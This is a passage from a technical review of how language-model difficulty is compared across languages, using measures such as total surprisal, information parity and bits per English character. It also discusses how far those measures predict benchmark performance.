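English looks hardest and X easiest by the averages only because English lacks the shortest sentence and X lacks the longest. In sentence 2, the only one that both languages have, X needs 1.5 times as many bits as English. We get the same ratio from the other two sentences by comparing both languages with Y. X needs 1.2 times as many bits as Y in sentence 1, and Y needs 1.25 times as many as English in sentence 3, so X needs 1.2 × 1.25 = 1.5 times as many as English. The regression estimates are 16, 40 and 80 for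 the sentence sizes and 1 for English, 1.25 for Y and 1.5 for X for the language factors. By these estimates, English would need 16 bits for sentence 1 and X would need 120 for sentence 3, which gives full averages of 45.3 bits for English, 56.7 for Y and 68 for X.

In real data the routes give different results, and the fit is a compromise between them. Mielke and colleagues also refined the noise term by treating a sentence as a series of n_i independent choices. Lucky and unlucky wordings then partly cancel in long sentences, just as the share of heads varies less over 100 coin flips than over 10. This version fitted the parliamentary data best, and they used it for their main results.

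The method assumes that sentences go missing at random, which is often untrue of translations, since translators may skip a sentence because it is difficult or unimportant. Mielke and colleagues therefore used complete data wherever they could, and used data with gaps only to compare translated text with text originally written in the same language. They also needed complete training data so that every language's model learned from the same content.

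### What predicted difficulty

Mielke and colleagues applied the method to the 21 parliamentary languages and to 106 Bibles in 62 languages. Since 14 languages are in both sets, the study covers 69. Each Bible contributed the same 25,996 verses. For each text, they trained two recurrent neural networks, one on characters and one on word pieces from byte-pair encoding. The Bibles' difficulty scores had a standard deviation of 0.076 for the word-piece model and 0.063 for the character model, so a typical Bible's bit count differed from the average by about 6% to 8%.

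Mielke and colleagues used the 2018 study's counts of inflectional categories but did not find its link between inflection and difficulty. The correlations with the new difficulty scores were 0.09 and 0.11, neither close to significant. They suspect that outliers such as Finnish, which has the most categories, drove the earlier result. Finnish was much easier for the newer and probably better-tuned models. Lithuanian, with 152 categories, was among the easiest languages, while German, with 38, was among the hardest.

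This second test covered only the same 21 languages, because nobody had counted inflectional categories for most of the Bible languages. It therefore shows that the 2018 finding depended on the models, but provides little evidence about the other 48 languages.

Two simple counts did predict difficulty. The number of distinct words in the training text was the best predictor for the word-piece model, with a correlation of about 0.75 across the Bible languages. For the character model, that correlation was close to zero, but the length of the text in characters was a significant predictor. Mielke and colleagues suggest that the Bibles are too short for a word-piece model to learn all the units of a language with a large vocabulary.

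The number of distinct words may reflect inflection, since each ending creates another word form. In the parliamentary data the two counts correlate at 0.67, and Mielke and colleagues concede that the original claim may be right.

Switching from characters to word pieces also reordered nearly all the languages, though German stayed the hardest. The sentences, translations and training texts were the same in both cases, so differences in total bits between languages depend on the kind of model as well as the languages themselves.

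### Goldfish and word order

In *Goldfish*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2024) trained more than 1,000 small models, each on one of 350 languages. They adjusted the size of each training set for the byte premium, so a "5-megabyte" Burmese model learned from about 25 megabytes of Burmese. They tested the models on FLORES-200 with total surprisal, which they call log-perplexity although they don't divide it by the number of tokens. They counted only the bits for the second half of each sentence, given the first half, to give multilingual models a chance to recognise the language.

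Chang and colleagues compared the Goldfish models, which have at most 125 million parameters, with four multilingual models released between 2022 and 2024, which have 4.5 to 10 billion. The Goldfish models still needed fewer bits than all four on 98 of 204 languages. Their advantage over XGLM 4.5B, one of the four, was about 2% in languages with a gigabyte of training text available and about 29% in languages with less. XGLM 7.5B, which covers only 30 mostly well-resourced languages, beat the Goldfish models on 28 of them.

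Counting the bits in the second half of each sentence works well for comparing models within a language, where every model predicts the same words, but less well for comparing languages. A German subordinate clause often ends with its verb, while the English version has the verb near the start, so the two second halves don't contain the same content.

*Left-Branching Transformers Excel at Right-Branching Languages* (Arzt, Hanbury and Blevins, 2026) compares languages using BPEC with the Goldfish models. With 5 megabytes of training text, word order made no visible difference. With 1,000 megabytes, languages with subject-verb-object order, such as English, needed the fewest bits, and languages that put the verb last, such as Japanese, needed the most. The result at 5 megabytes is consistent with the Bible study, where most texts had about 3.6 million characters and word order had no significant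 effect.

Arzt and colleagues attribute the pattern to the quality of the training data. The Goldfish training sets are equal in size, so quantity alone can't explain the pattern, and well-resourced languages mostly have English-like word order. Arzt and colleagues also trained models on 192 artificial languages that share one grammar and vocabulary and differ only in word order. These models did best when modifiers came before the words they modify, as in Japanese. The same architecture thus did best with opposite word orders on artificial and natural languages, which is good evidence that the advantage of English-like word order doesn't come from the architecture.

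### Information parity

Tsvetkov and Kipnis (2024), in *Information Parity*, express a language's total relative to English under the same model:

IP_L = S_E / S_L

If the English text has 100 bits and its translation has 200, the IP is 0.5, and the translation has 1 / 0.5 = 2 times as many bits. An IP of 1 means that both have the same number of bits, and a value above 1 means that the translation has fewer. GPT-2 averages 143 bits per English sentence and 359 per Russian one, so the IP of Russian is 0.40.

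The idea for IP comes from compression. Tsvetkov and Kipnis imagine an ideal compressor that encodes text as efficiently as possible in any language. No such compressor is available, so they use the model's own performance on English instead, because English dominated the training data of popular models. IP measures how close the model comes to its English efficiency in another language. They propose it as a predictor of how well a model performs tasks in each language.

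They computed IP for five chat models on FLORES-200. The table shows IP for four of the models and six of the 49 languages. The last column is the reciprocal of the largest model's IP.

| Language | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B | Bits relative to English, Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 1.3 |
| Russian | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 1.4 |
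| Chinese | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 1.6 |
| Hungarian | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 1.6 |
| Hindi | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 2.1 |
| Burmese | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 3.7 |

Differences in IP are easy to misread because the bits are in the denominator. A drop from 0.9 to 0.8 raises the bits from 1.11 to 1.25 times the English total, while a drop from 0.3 to 0.2 raises them from 3.3 to 5 times.

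The two Llama columns are almost identical. No language's IP changed by more than 0.05 between 7 and 70 billion parameters. The larger model may still be better at Hindi, because larger models usually need fewer bits in every language, and IP stays the same if the English and Hindi totals fall by the same proportion. But the totals can also fall by different proportions. In the compression tests by Tan and colleagues, the larger version of Falcon-H1 closed most of the gap between English and other languages.

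### How the measures are related

For one model and one parallel text, IP follows directly from BPEC:

IP_L = S_E / S_L = (S_E / c_E) / (S_L / c_E) = BPEC_E / BPEC_L

BPEC_E is simply the BPC of the English text. The total can be recovered from either measure:

S_L = c_E × BPEC_L = S_E / IP_L

All three therefore rank languages in the same order, except that higher is better for IP, so *Apples to Apples?* treats BPEC and IP as transformations of total surprisal and does not test them separately. The 2018 scores for English and Finnish give an IP of 0.85 / 1.05 = 0.81. This IP compares two models, because the 2018 study trained a separate model for each language.

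The difficulty scores of Mielke and colleagues also compare total bits for the same content. With no missing translations and the simple noise term, d_L − d_E is the average, over sentences, of the logarithm of S_L / S_E. In the example above, X has a difficulty factor of 1.5 and English has a factor of 1, which corresponds to an IP of 0.67 for X.

IP and total surprisal are no longer equivalent if researchers compute a ratio for each sentence and then average the ratios. Suppose two English sentences have 10 and 100 bits. Their translations have 20 and 100 bits in language X, and 11 and 120 bits in language Y. X needs fewer bits in total (120 against 131), so dividing the English total by each language's total gives X the higher IP (0.92 against 0.84). Averaging the two sentence ratios reverses the order, with 0.75 for X and 0.87 for Y, because the short sentence counts as much as the long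 one. Poelman and de Lhoneux sum the bits before dividing. Tsvetkov and Kipnis report "mean values", which suggests that they averaged over sentences, so their figures may differ somewhat from ratios of totals.

### English as a moving reference

Using IP to compare models creates a larger problem, because IP depends on each model's English total and so rises when a model gets worse at English. BPEC avoids this by dividing by a character count, which is the same for every model.

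The invented example below starts with a model that needs 100 bits for an English text and 150 for the Swedish version, then changes it in three ways. The last two columns use a fixed reference of 100 bits instead of the model's own English total.

| | English | Swedish | IP of Swedish | Swedish, fixed reference | English, fixed reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100 bits | 150 bits | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
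| Learns Swedish, forgets some English | 130 bits | 130 bits | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Forgets English, learns nothing | 150 bits | 150 bits | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Improves in both, more in English | 80 bits | 140 bits | 0.57 | 0.71 | 1.25 |

The third model reaches perfect parity although it predicts Swedish no better than before. The fourth predicts both languages better, but its IP falls.

This happens when developers adapt an English model to another language, because models tend to lose some of their English. Glocker, Kukk and colleagues (2025), in *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality*, met the problem when they adapted small English models to 12 languages, from Swedish and Persian to Northern Sámi and Zulu. The "curse" is the tendency of a model to get worse at individual languages when many share its limited capacity. They replaced each model's own English total with that of their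 largest English model, which has 572 million parameters. This also let them score English itself and so measure how much of it each model had forgotten.

With a fixed reference, the numerator is constant, so the score is inversely proportional to total surprisal. It ranks models and languages exactly as BPEC does, and it no longer measures inequality within a model. A score of 1 for Swedish means that the model predicts Swedish as well as the reference model predicts English, regardless of how well the model itself predicts English. Dividing a model's Swedish score by its English score gives the original IP, which is 0.71 / 1.25 = 0.57 for the fourth model in the table.

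Glocker and colleagues tested whether enlarging a model before teaching it a new language helps. They compared a 180-million-parameter model with one they had enlarged to 572 million parameters and trained further on English. They then trained both on the same text in the new language. On parallel paragraphs, the larger model had the higher IP in all 12 languages. The gain was 0.111 for Swedish and 0.099 for Persian, but only 0.015 for Northern Sámi and 0.013 for Zulu, which have far less training text. If Swedish had started at an IP of 0.60, its gain would mean about 16% fewer bits.

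They also trained models on all 12 languages at once, and the effect of model size depended on the length of the test passages. On single sentences, the larger model's IP ranged from 0.031 lower to 0.036 higher than the smaller one's, depending on the language. On paragraphs, the larger model's IP was higher in every language, by 0.048 to 0.087. Glocker and colleagues conclude that larger models make better use of long contexts. FLORES-200 scores computed one sentence at a time would not show this advantage.

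The adapted models also beat multilingual models with up to 22 times as many parameters, including Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3.5 4B, on eight of the 13 languages (the 12 plus English). The larger models had better IP in Swedish, Persian, Central Kurdish and Southern Pashto, and were better at English. The original IP would have made this comparison less clear, because the English total in its numerator would have differed for each model.

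Another solution is to avoid using English as the reference. In *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023) compared each model with a small baseline model trained on a million tokens of the same language. They used one tokenizer per language, so averages per token were comparable within that language. They then estimated how much text a single-language model of the same size would need to predict equally well. For languages with little text, adding a moderate amount of text in other languages improved predictions as much as having up to 33% more data. For well-resourced languages, it made predictions worse, in some cases as much as removing over 85% of the data.

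This unit is easier to interpret than a ratio of bits, and the method doesn't need parallel text. But the method measures each language only against itself. Two languages could both score 100 million tokens even if one took twice as many bits for the same content, because a model may learn more about one language than the other from a given amount of text.

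## Whether translations carry equal information

Comparisons of total bits assume that a sentence and its translation mean the same thing, so if the translation takes more bits, the model must be worse at predicting that language. Poelman and de Lhoneux reject this inference because bits measure how probable a sequence of words is under the model, and two sentences can have the same meaning without being equally probable. *Apples to Apples?* defends the comparison for translations when it is averaged over several hundred sentences. It also assumes that all languages carry roughly the same amount of information, which linguists have disputed for decades.

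### Meaning and information

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, defined the information in a message by how probable the message was among all those the sender could have chosen. This definition does not depend on what the message means.

To see why this matters for translations, we can split a sentence's total surprisal into two parts:

total surprisal = −log₂ P(meaning) − log₂ P(wording | meaning)

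P(meaning) is the combined probability of all the sentences that express the meaning, assuming that each sentence has only one meaning. Suppose English has only two ways to ask whether someone plays chess. A model gives "Can you play chess?" a probability of 3/128 and "Do you know how to play chess?" a probability of 1/128. The meaning then has a probability of 4/128, or 1/32, which is 5 bits, while the common wording has 5.4 bits and the rarer one has 7. Suppose also that Spanish has only one wording, and a Spanish model gives it a probability of 1/32, which is 5 bits. The two models give the meaning the same probability, but English appears to be harder by 0.4 or 2 bits, depending on which wording is in the test set.

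Grammar can also change how much a sentence states. Mielke and colleagues note that English almost forces speakers to mark whether a noun is singular or plural, but lets them omit how they know what they are saying. Other languages have different requirements. If the translation of "The cat slept." must mark the cat's sex, and both sexes are equally likely in the context, the marking adds 1 bit. Agreement markings on other words add almost nothing, because the first marking makes them predictable. If the verb ending must also show whether the speaker saw the event or only heard about it, and speakers report what they saw three times out of four, the ending adds 0.4 bits for something the speaker saw and 2 bits for hearsay, or 0.8 bits on average.

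Such markings may add less information in translated text. The English source doesn't give the cat's sex, so the translator will often use a default form, which the model can learn to expect. But Mielke and colleagues mention that translators also add and remove information out of carelessness, to show off, or to allow for what readers already know.

Five extra two-way choices in a sentence would add at most 5 bits on average if the model predicts them well. That is about 3.5% of the 143 bits GPT-2 needed for an average English sentence from FLORES-200, far too little to explain why it needed two and a half times as many bits for Russian. For a better model that needs half as many bits, the same choices would make up 7%. As models improve, differences between the languages themselves could account for more of the remaining gap.

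In 2019, Mielke and colleagues suspected that imperfect models explained much of the difference in bits between translations, and hoped that careful translators had kept the content equal.

### One English source and four German versions

Poelman and de Lhoneux compared six measures: information per token, perplexity, BPC, BPEC, IP and MRR. They trained small Llama 3-style models on about 212,000 aligned passages from the European Parliament corpus and 11.3 million from the United Nations corpus. For each corpus, they trained a model with about 143 million parameters for each language and a multilingual model with about 279 million.

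For single-language models trained on United Nations text and evaluated on FLORES-200, Chinese stood out as hardest by BPC, and French by BPEC and IP, although French had fewer bits per token than English. Poelman and de Lhoneux attribute the French result to long translations and ask whether it shows that French is harder to model. Length alone doesn't raise total surprisal, since predictable words add few bits. The French translations must therefore include more content, use less predictable wording, or contain words that the model should have predicted better, and total surprisal doesn't distinguish among these explanations.

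Poelman and de Lhoneux's main experiment tests whether the ranking of two languages stays the same when the wording changes. They used 1,997 English sentences from news articles, each with four German versions by human translators. Two are independent translations, and the other two are paraphrases of them, whose writers had to change the wording as much as possible. They call a sentence consistent if all four German versions score better than the English one or all four score worse. If the English score falls between the German ones, which language looks easier depends on the German version chosen.

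They also compared averages over all the sentences. In the original sets, each of the four German columns comes from one translation or paraphrase. They then made new sets by sorting the four versions of each sentence by score, so one set contains the easiest version of every sentence and another the hardest. The table gives the results for the models trained on parliamentary text, with information per token in nats.

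| Models | Measure | Inconsistent sentences | English average | German averages, original sets | German averages, sorted sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per language | Information per token | 47% | 6.91 | 6.43 to 6.64 | 5.89 to 7.23 |
| One per language | BPC | 50% | 2.27 | 2.09 to 2.20 | 1.82 to 2.44 |
| One per language | MRR | 50% | 0.186 | 0.196 to 0.212 | 0.146 to 0.260 |
| Multilingual | Information per token | 51% | 7.05 | 6.81 to 7.02 | 6.25 to 7.60 |
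| Multilingual | BPC | 52% | 2.54 | 2.40 to 2.51 | 2.13 to 2.77 |
| Multilingual | MRR | 51% | 0.214 | 0.225 to 0.237 | 0.174 to 0.287 |

On every measure, about half of the sentences are inconsistent, meaning that the English score falls between the lowest and highest of the four German scores. This would happen 60% of the time if the English score were a fifth random draw from the same distribution as the German scores. The observed rates are not much lower, so a single sentence provides very little evidence about which language is easier for a model.

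The averages are more stable. In the original sets, German looks easier than English on all three measures, whichever version we use. But after sorting, German looks easier than English in the easiest set and harder in the hardest one. Poelman and de Lhoneux conclude that a researcher could get opposite results from two test sets with the same meaning.

### What sorting by score can prove

The sorted sets prove that sentences with the same meaning can produce either ranking, but they don't show that this is likely with a real test set. Sorting by score creates a gap even when the versions differ only by chance, just as a class would look better or worse if its teacher kept only each pupil's best or worst of four test attempts.

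The table allows a rough estimate of how likely a reversal is. The lowest and highest of four random draws from a normal distribution are, on average, about two standard deviations apart. In the single-language models, the lowest and highest sorted averages for information per token are 1.34 nats apart, so the versions of a typical sentence have a standard deviation of about 0.65 nats. If someone picked a German version at random for each of the 1,997 sentences, the average would vary by only about 0.65 / √1,997 ≈ 0.015 nats. The gap between English and German is about 0.35 nats, more than 20 times as large. A translator could reverse the ranking only by consistently choosing wordings that are hard for the model.

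Translators do have consistent styles, however, and the original sets are better evidence of this than the sorted ones. The original sets' averages differ by up to 0.21 nats, far more than random choices would produce. In the multilingual model, the hardest of these four sets averages 7.02, compared with 7.05 for English. German did better than English in all four sets, but another translator with a slightly different style could have reversed the order.

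These results cover information per token, BPC and MRR, which all divide by the length of each German version. The experiment doesn't include BPEC or IP, the only two of the six measures that compare total surprisal for the same content.

### The reply in *Apples to Apples?*

The second experiment in *Apples to Apples?* repeats the test with total surprisal and leaves out the paraphrases, on the grounds that paraphrases often differ in meaning. For example, knowing how to play chess means knowing the rules, but "Can you play chess?" may also be a question about whether there is a board or whether the time is right. Translators have less freedom than paraphrasers because they have to stay close to the source.

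The experiment uses the two independent German translations and two sorted sets, one with the lower-scoring translation of each sentence and the other with the higher-scoring one. The models are the small English and German ones from the paper's first experiment. English had lower total surprisal than all four German sets. On perplexity, information per token and MRR, the ranking of English and German depended on which German set was used, especially for models with vocabularies of about 33,000 tokens or more.

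The paper also tested how many sentences are needed for a stable ranking, using random samples of different sizes with 15 seeds for each size. Rankings were unstable with up to 100 sentences and became stable at around 500.

Leaving out the paraphrases makes sense for assessing test sets such as FLORES-200, whose translators were not trying to change the wording as much as possible, but it also makes the test easier to pass. The lower of two random draws is on average 0.56 standard deviations below the mean, while the lowest of four is 1.03 below it, so sorting two versions moves the averages only about half as far. The BPC results suggest that this matters, because BPC failed the test with four versions but gave a stable ranking with two, although the models also differed. *Apples to Apples?* concedes that with the paraphrases included, the easiest German set might need fewer bits than English.

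BPC and BPB also ranked English and German in the same order for every German set, but it was a different order from total surprisal's. A stable ranking can therefore be wrong, so the experiment alone can't show that total surprisal gives the right order.

Both experiments cover only English and German, which limits the reply more than the original objection. One pair of languages is enough to show that equal meaning doesn't determine the ranking, but not that total surprisal usually gives a stable one. Stability depends on the size of the gap between the languages. In the 2018 study by Cotterell and colleagues, German needed 22% more bits than English, while Danish and English were nearly equal. A change of translator that still leaves German needing more bits than English could easily reorder English and Danish.

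The figure of 500 sentences also depends on the size of the gap. A gap one quarter as large would require 16 times as many sentences, about 8,000, to distinguish it equally well from random variation. FLORES-200 has about 2,000. A larger sample wouldn't remove the effect of a translator's style, which is present in every sentence.

### How much the translator changes the total

Mielke and colleagues measured this effect in 2019 with total surprisal. Their Bible collection includes 11 German, 11 French and four English versions, and their regression estimated a separate difficulty score for each. With the word-piece model, the standard deviation of the scores was about 0.05 among the German and French Bibles, compared with 0.076 among all 106 Bibles. With the character model, it was about 0.04, compared with 0.063. Differences between versions in one language therefore account for a little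 over 40% of the total variance.

Bibles range from archaic to colloquial, so other texts may vary less. Mielke and colleagues also used a collection from machine translation competitions in which each sentence has four English translations. The standard deviation among the translations was 0.01 with the word-piece model and 0.03 with the character model.

We can use these figures to estimate how large a gap between two languages must be to rule out translation style as the cause. If style has a standard deviation of 0.05 in each language, the difference between two single translations has a standard deviation of about 0.07. A gap would then have to exceed roughly 15% to fall outside the usual 95% range. With the values from the competition texts, the threshold is between 3% and 9%. These estimates are rough because they come from a few translations into a few languages, but they are more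 useful than the sorted sets for judging a published gap.

### Original text and translated text

Translators may also tend to make language simpler or more regular. FLORES-200 started from English sentences, so its English text is original and its text in every other language is translated. If translated text is easier to predict, the comparison favours every language except English.

The European Parliament proceedings record the language each speaker used, so Mielke and colleagues could test this. They divided each language into original and translated text and treated the two parts as separate languages. No sentence can be in both parts of the same language, but they could still compare the parts with a regression that uses each sentence's versions in other languages. This controls for content, in case German speakers in the parliament tend to discuss more complicated matters.

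In the eight languages with at least 500 original sentences, original text was harder for the models than translated text by 0.027 (± 0.023), or just under 3%. However, the models had been trained mostly on translations, which may explain the difference. Mielke and colleagues then trained new models on equal amounts of original and translated text, balancing one of ten languages at a time. The difference was now −0.0044 (± 0.022), indistinguishable from zero.

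Translated text is therefore probably not much easier to predict in itself, although a difference of about 2% is within the uncertainty. The similarity between the model's training text and the test text matters more. The first comparison favoured translations because the models had seen mostly translations. A model that has learned a language mainly from original web pages could instead need slightly more bits for a translated test set than for original text with the same content.

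Some translations in the parliamentary records went through a third language. A Finnish speech, for example, might have been translated into English, French or German and then into Bulgarian. The translated half of the data may therefore be less typical of direct translation.

### Information rates in speech

Even a perfect translation could need more bits than its source if languages differ in how much information they use to express the same content. Some of the best-known evidence that languages are similar comes from *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019), which measured how many syllables per second people speak in 17 languages and how many bits each syllable carries.

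CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* gives a range of 5 to 8 bits per syllable. The next syllable is therefore as uncertain as a choice among 32 equally likely syllables at the low end and 256 at the high end. Speakers of languages with fewer bits per syllable talk faster. Dan Dediu, one of the researchers, says in Language Magazine that the syllable rate is about 50% higher in Japanese and Spanish than in Vietnamese and Thai. Multiplying bits per syllable by syllables per second gives about 39 bits per second in every language. A language with 5 bits per syllable would reach this rate at 7.8 syllables per second, and one with 8 bits at 4.9.

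Two languages can convey the same number of bits per second but use different numbers of bits for the same message. At 39 bits per second, a text that takes 60 seconds to read aloud has 2,340 bits. If its translation takes 66 seconds, it has 2,574 bits, or 10% more. The finding would support equal totals only if translations took equally long to say. The bits also measure how predictable the syllables are, not how much meaning the speaker conveys. But the study does show that a difference per unit can disappear when the number of units is taken into account.

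*Phonotactic Complexity and its Trade-offs* (2020) found a similar pattern within words. It used language models to measure how predictable the sequence of sounds in a word is, and languages with less predictable sequences had shorter words. A language can therefore have more bits per sound without more bits per word.

### Grammatical complexity

Linguists have usually discussed equal complexity in terms of grammar. In 1958, Charles Hockett wrote that the total grammatical complexity of all languages seemed to be about the same, with simpler word forms making up for more complex syntax and vice versa. *Complexity trade-offs and equi-complexity in natural languages* (Bentz, Gutierrez-Vasques and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 28 measures from seven research teams, covering 80 languages in all. The measures include the number of forms per word, sentence length and the distance between grammatically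 related words.

They treated trade-offs and equal complexity as separate questions because a trade-off doesn't imply equal total complexity. Suppose three languages score 1, 2 and 3 for the complexity of their word forms and 9, 6 and 3 for their syntax. The two sets of scores have a perfect negative correlation, but the totals are 10, 8 and 6.

About a third of the significant correlations between measures were negative, as expected if there were a trade-off. For example, Mandarin Chinese had more complex syntax but simpler word forms than Turkish. To test overall complexity, Bentz and colleagues applied 22 of the measures to 44 languages. Only five of the 946 language pairs differed significantly. Four of these paired Ancient Greek with a modern European language, and the fifth was Romanian and English. Bentz and colleagues conclude that the data largely confirm equal complexity.

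This conclusion is too strong. The test looks for a general shift across 22 very different measures, and Bentz and colleagues acknowledge that the wide spread of values within each language makes significant results less likely. Their correction for 946 comparisons made them less likely still. Even the difference between Ancient Greek, which had the highest median complexity, and Vietnamese, which had the lowest, wasn't significant. Also, 31 of the 44 languages are Indo-European. The study shows that these measures can't reliably rank languages by overall complexity, which is weaker than showing that the languages are equally complex.

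Grammatical complexity also has little direct bearing on the total number of bits a text needs. A complicated set of case endings adds few bits if the rest of the sentence determines which ending to use. Two languages could have equally complex grammars but need different numbers of bits for the same content, or differ in complexity but need the same number.

### Bits per word and per character

Koplenig, Wolfer and Meyer (2023), in *A large quantitative analysis of written language*, measured predictability directly and reached the opposite conclusion. They collected 41 multilingual corpora with 6,513 documents in 2,069 languages. They ran PPM, a compression program that predicts the next symbol from up to 32 preceding ones, on each document. They used the way compression improved as PPM processed more text to estimate how many bits per word and per character it would need with unlimited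 text.

They reasoned that if all languages were equally complex, differences within a corpus would be noise and the rankings in two corpora would not agree. But the rankings did agree, with a median correlation between pairs of corpora of 0.74 for bits per word and 0.59 for bits per character. For fully parallel corpora, the figures were 0.78 and 0.68. Languages with more speakers also tended to have more bits per word and per character.

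*Looking forward* (2025), a survey of linguistic methods, objects that much of this text is translated and that translation may reduce complexity, but it doesn't test the objection. The balanced comparison by Mielke and colleagues suggests that translation has only a small effect on predictability, at least in parliamentary speeches. Translation might still influence the result for speaker numbers if languages with few speakers are represented mainly by translated texts such as Bibles.

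The choice of unit is a bigger problem. Finnish *talossa* is one word, while its English equivalent, "in the house", is three. If both have 12 bits, Finnish has 12 bits per word and English has 4. Finnish would rank above English in every corpus because of how it builds words, so the rankings would agree even if every translation had the same total information. Koplenig and colleagues repeated the analysis after reducing the words of one corpus to their dictionary forms, and the rankings still agreed (median 0.56 for words). This removes the Finnish ending but still leaves one Finnish word for three English ones.

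That explanation less easily accounts for the median correlation of 0.37 between rankings by bits per word in one corpus and rankings by bits per character in another. Unequal totals could produce this correlation, but so could equal totals if languages that use fewer words for the same content also tend to use fewer characters. The total bits for each parallel text would help separate these explanations, but the study compares only averages per symbol.

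Shani and colleagues cite a later study by Koplenig and others, from 2025, as evidence that languages differ systematically in bits per character and per word, but that features such as word length balance these differences. Shani and colleagues take the differences to reflect how languages encode information, rather than how hard they are to learn.

### What a gap in total bits can still show

None of these studies measures how many bits an ideal model would need for a text and for its translation. *Apples to Apples?* argues that total surprisal would be the least biased measure even if those numbers differed, because the remaining difference would come from the languages and not from the tokenizer or the script. This is a good reason to prefer total surprisal to BPC or perplexity. But if part of a gap in surprisal comes from the languages, we can't attribute the whole gap to the model.

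Poelman and de Lhoneux point to a more direct approach that Sproat and colleagues proposed in 2014. It would use a database of close translations in very different languages, with detailed labels for the grammatical and semantic features each sentence expresses. Researchers could check what each translation adds or leaves out. The database appears never to have been completed.

Until such data exist, separate models with equal training content roughly indicate how large the differences between languages can be. The totals typically differed from the average by 6% to 8% in the Bible study, and from English by at most 28% in the 2018 study. These differences partly reflect translators' styles and the models' weaknesses, so the part due to the languages is probably smaller, unless the models' weaknesses hide it.

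In the 2024 results of Tsvetkov and Kipnis, Llama 2 70B needed 2.1 times as many bits for Hindi as for English and 3.7 times as many for Burmese. Translation and grammar are very unlikely to explain most of these gaps. But a change of translator or a few obligatory grammatical markings could produce a gap of 5% or 10%, even if the model had learned both languages equally well.

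## Whether the measures predict how well a model works in a language

A large gap in total bits shows that a model predicts text in one language less well than in another, but someone who asks the model a question cares whether the answer is right. Researchers therefore compare bit counts with scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. The correlation is strong across languages but weak across models that share a design and training text but have different tokenizers.

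### The 2024 validation of information parity

Tsvetkov and Kipnis tested IP as a predictor by correlating it with the scores of their five chat models (Mistral 7B, Gemma 2B and three sizes of Llama 2) on translated benchmarks. They did the same for the token premium, the number of tokens a text takes relative to its English version. The table gives the average correlations over the five models, ignoring the sign.

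| Benchmark | Task | IP | Token premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | exam questions in many subjects | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| ARC | school science questions | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| HellaSwag | choosing the right ending for a passage | 0.89 | 0.75 |

A correlation of 0.95 means that IP accounts for about 90% of the variance in MMLU scores between languages, and 0.83 means about 69%. IP also correlated with MMLU when it was computed from Tatoeba, a collection of user-contributed translations, instead of FLORES-200. Those correlations ranged from 0.89 to 0.97 in the three models with published figures.

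IP can differ widely between two languages with similar token counts. Llama 2's tokenizer splits Hungarian into 1.78 times as many tokens as English, and Basque into 1.79 times as many, but the 7-billion-parameter model has an IP of 0.61 for Hungarian and 0.34 for Basque. Both languages use the Latin alphabet, which keeps their token counts low, but the model has learned much less Basque.

Tsvetkov and Kipnis also tested whether each measure helps predict scores once the other is known. For each task, they used linear regression to predict the scores from one measure, then checked whether adding the other significantly reduced the error.

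| Model | Tasks improved by adding IP | Tasks improved by adding the token premium |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 10 | 10 |
| Gemma 2B | 7 | 3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 | 2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 8 | 4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 9 | 5 |

The suggestion that IP already contains the information in the token premium is roughly true of Gemma and the smallest Llama model, but not of Mistral, where each measure improved predictions equally often. For Mistral, the token premium alone also significantly predicted performance on more tasks than IP did, 15 compared with 12.

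### Limits of the validation

Tsvetkov and Kipnis's correlations for Gemma 2B and Llama 2 13B come from MMLU results in no more than eight languages. With eight languages, the 95% interval around IP's correlation of 0.96 for Gemma runs from about 0.8 to 0.99, which is too wide to distinguish IP from the token premium, whose correlation was 0.95.

The published scores for Llama 2 7B cover more languages, but in nine of them, including Arabic, Hindi and Tamil, the model scored between 25% and 28%. This is close to the 25% expected from random guessing, since MMLU questions have four options. All nine languages have an IP below 0.5. The high correlation therefore partly reflects the gap between languages in which the model can answer some questions and those in which it can't. For 15 languages with an IP above 0.6, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.76, which is still substantial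 but leaves more than 40% of the variance unexplained.

The translations may also inflate the correlation. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 translated all three benchmarks, and it was probably weak in many of the same languages as the models under test. A bad translation can make a question unanswerable, which lowers the score in the languages with a low IP. *Apples to Apples?* recommends professional translations for this reason. It also notes that tests written separately for each country agree better with people's preferences than translated tests do, but their questions aren't matched for difficulty, so equal scores in two languages don't show equal ability.

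Tsvetkov and Kipnis mention two further problems. The models may have seen the parallel texts during training, which would lower the texts' bit counts. Chat models' extra training to follow instructions may also change how well they compress text.

Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, measured a related effect of this extra training in newer models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. They used MultiBLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in 101 languages. One sentence in each pair has a grammatical error. Averaged over the largest model in each of six families, the original version gave the correct sentence the higher probability 81.9% of the time, and the chat version did so 78.3% of the time. But when Chen and Jumelet asked the models which sentence was correct, the two versions scored almost the same, at 70.1% and 69.6%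 respectively.

The extra training removed about 18% of the models' margin over chance in the languages with the least web text, but only 7% in those with the most. A chat model's probabilities can therefore be a distorted measure of its ability, and the distortion varies by language. Some of the drop may come from the test format, since the chat versions received each sentence inside a chat template and the original versions received plain text.

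### Training data as a common cause

More training text in a language lowers a model's bit counts and also teaches it facts and skills that raise its benchmark scores. IP and scores would then be correlated even if neither affected the other. In the three Llama 2 models, IP correlated with a language's share of the training text at 0.56 to 0.76. The share predicted scores less well than IP did, but this is weak evidence against a common cause, because shares usually include a few large values and many tiny ones, which a straight line fits badly.

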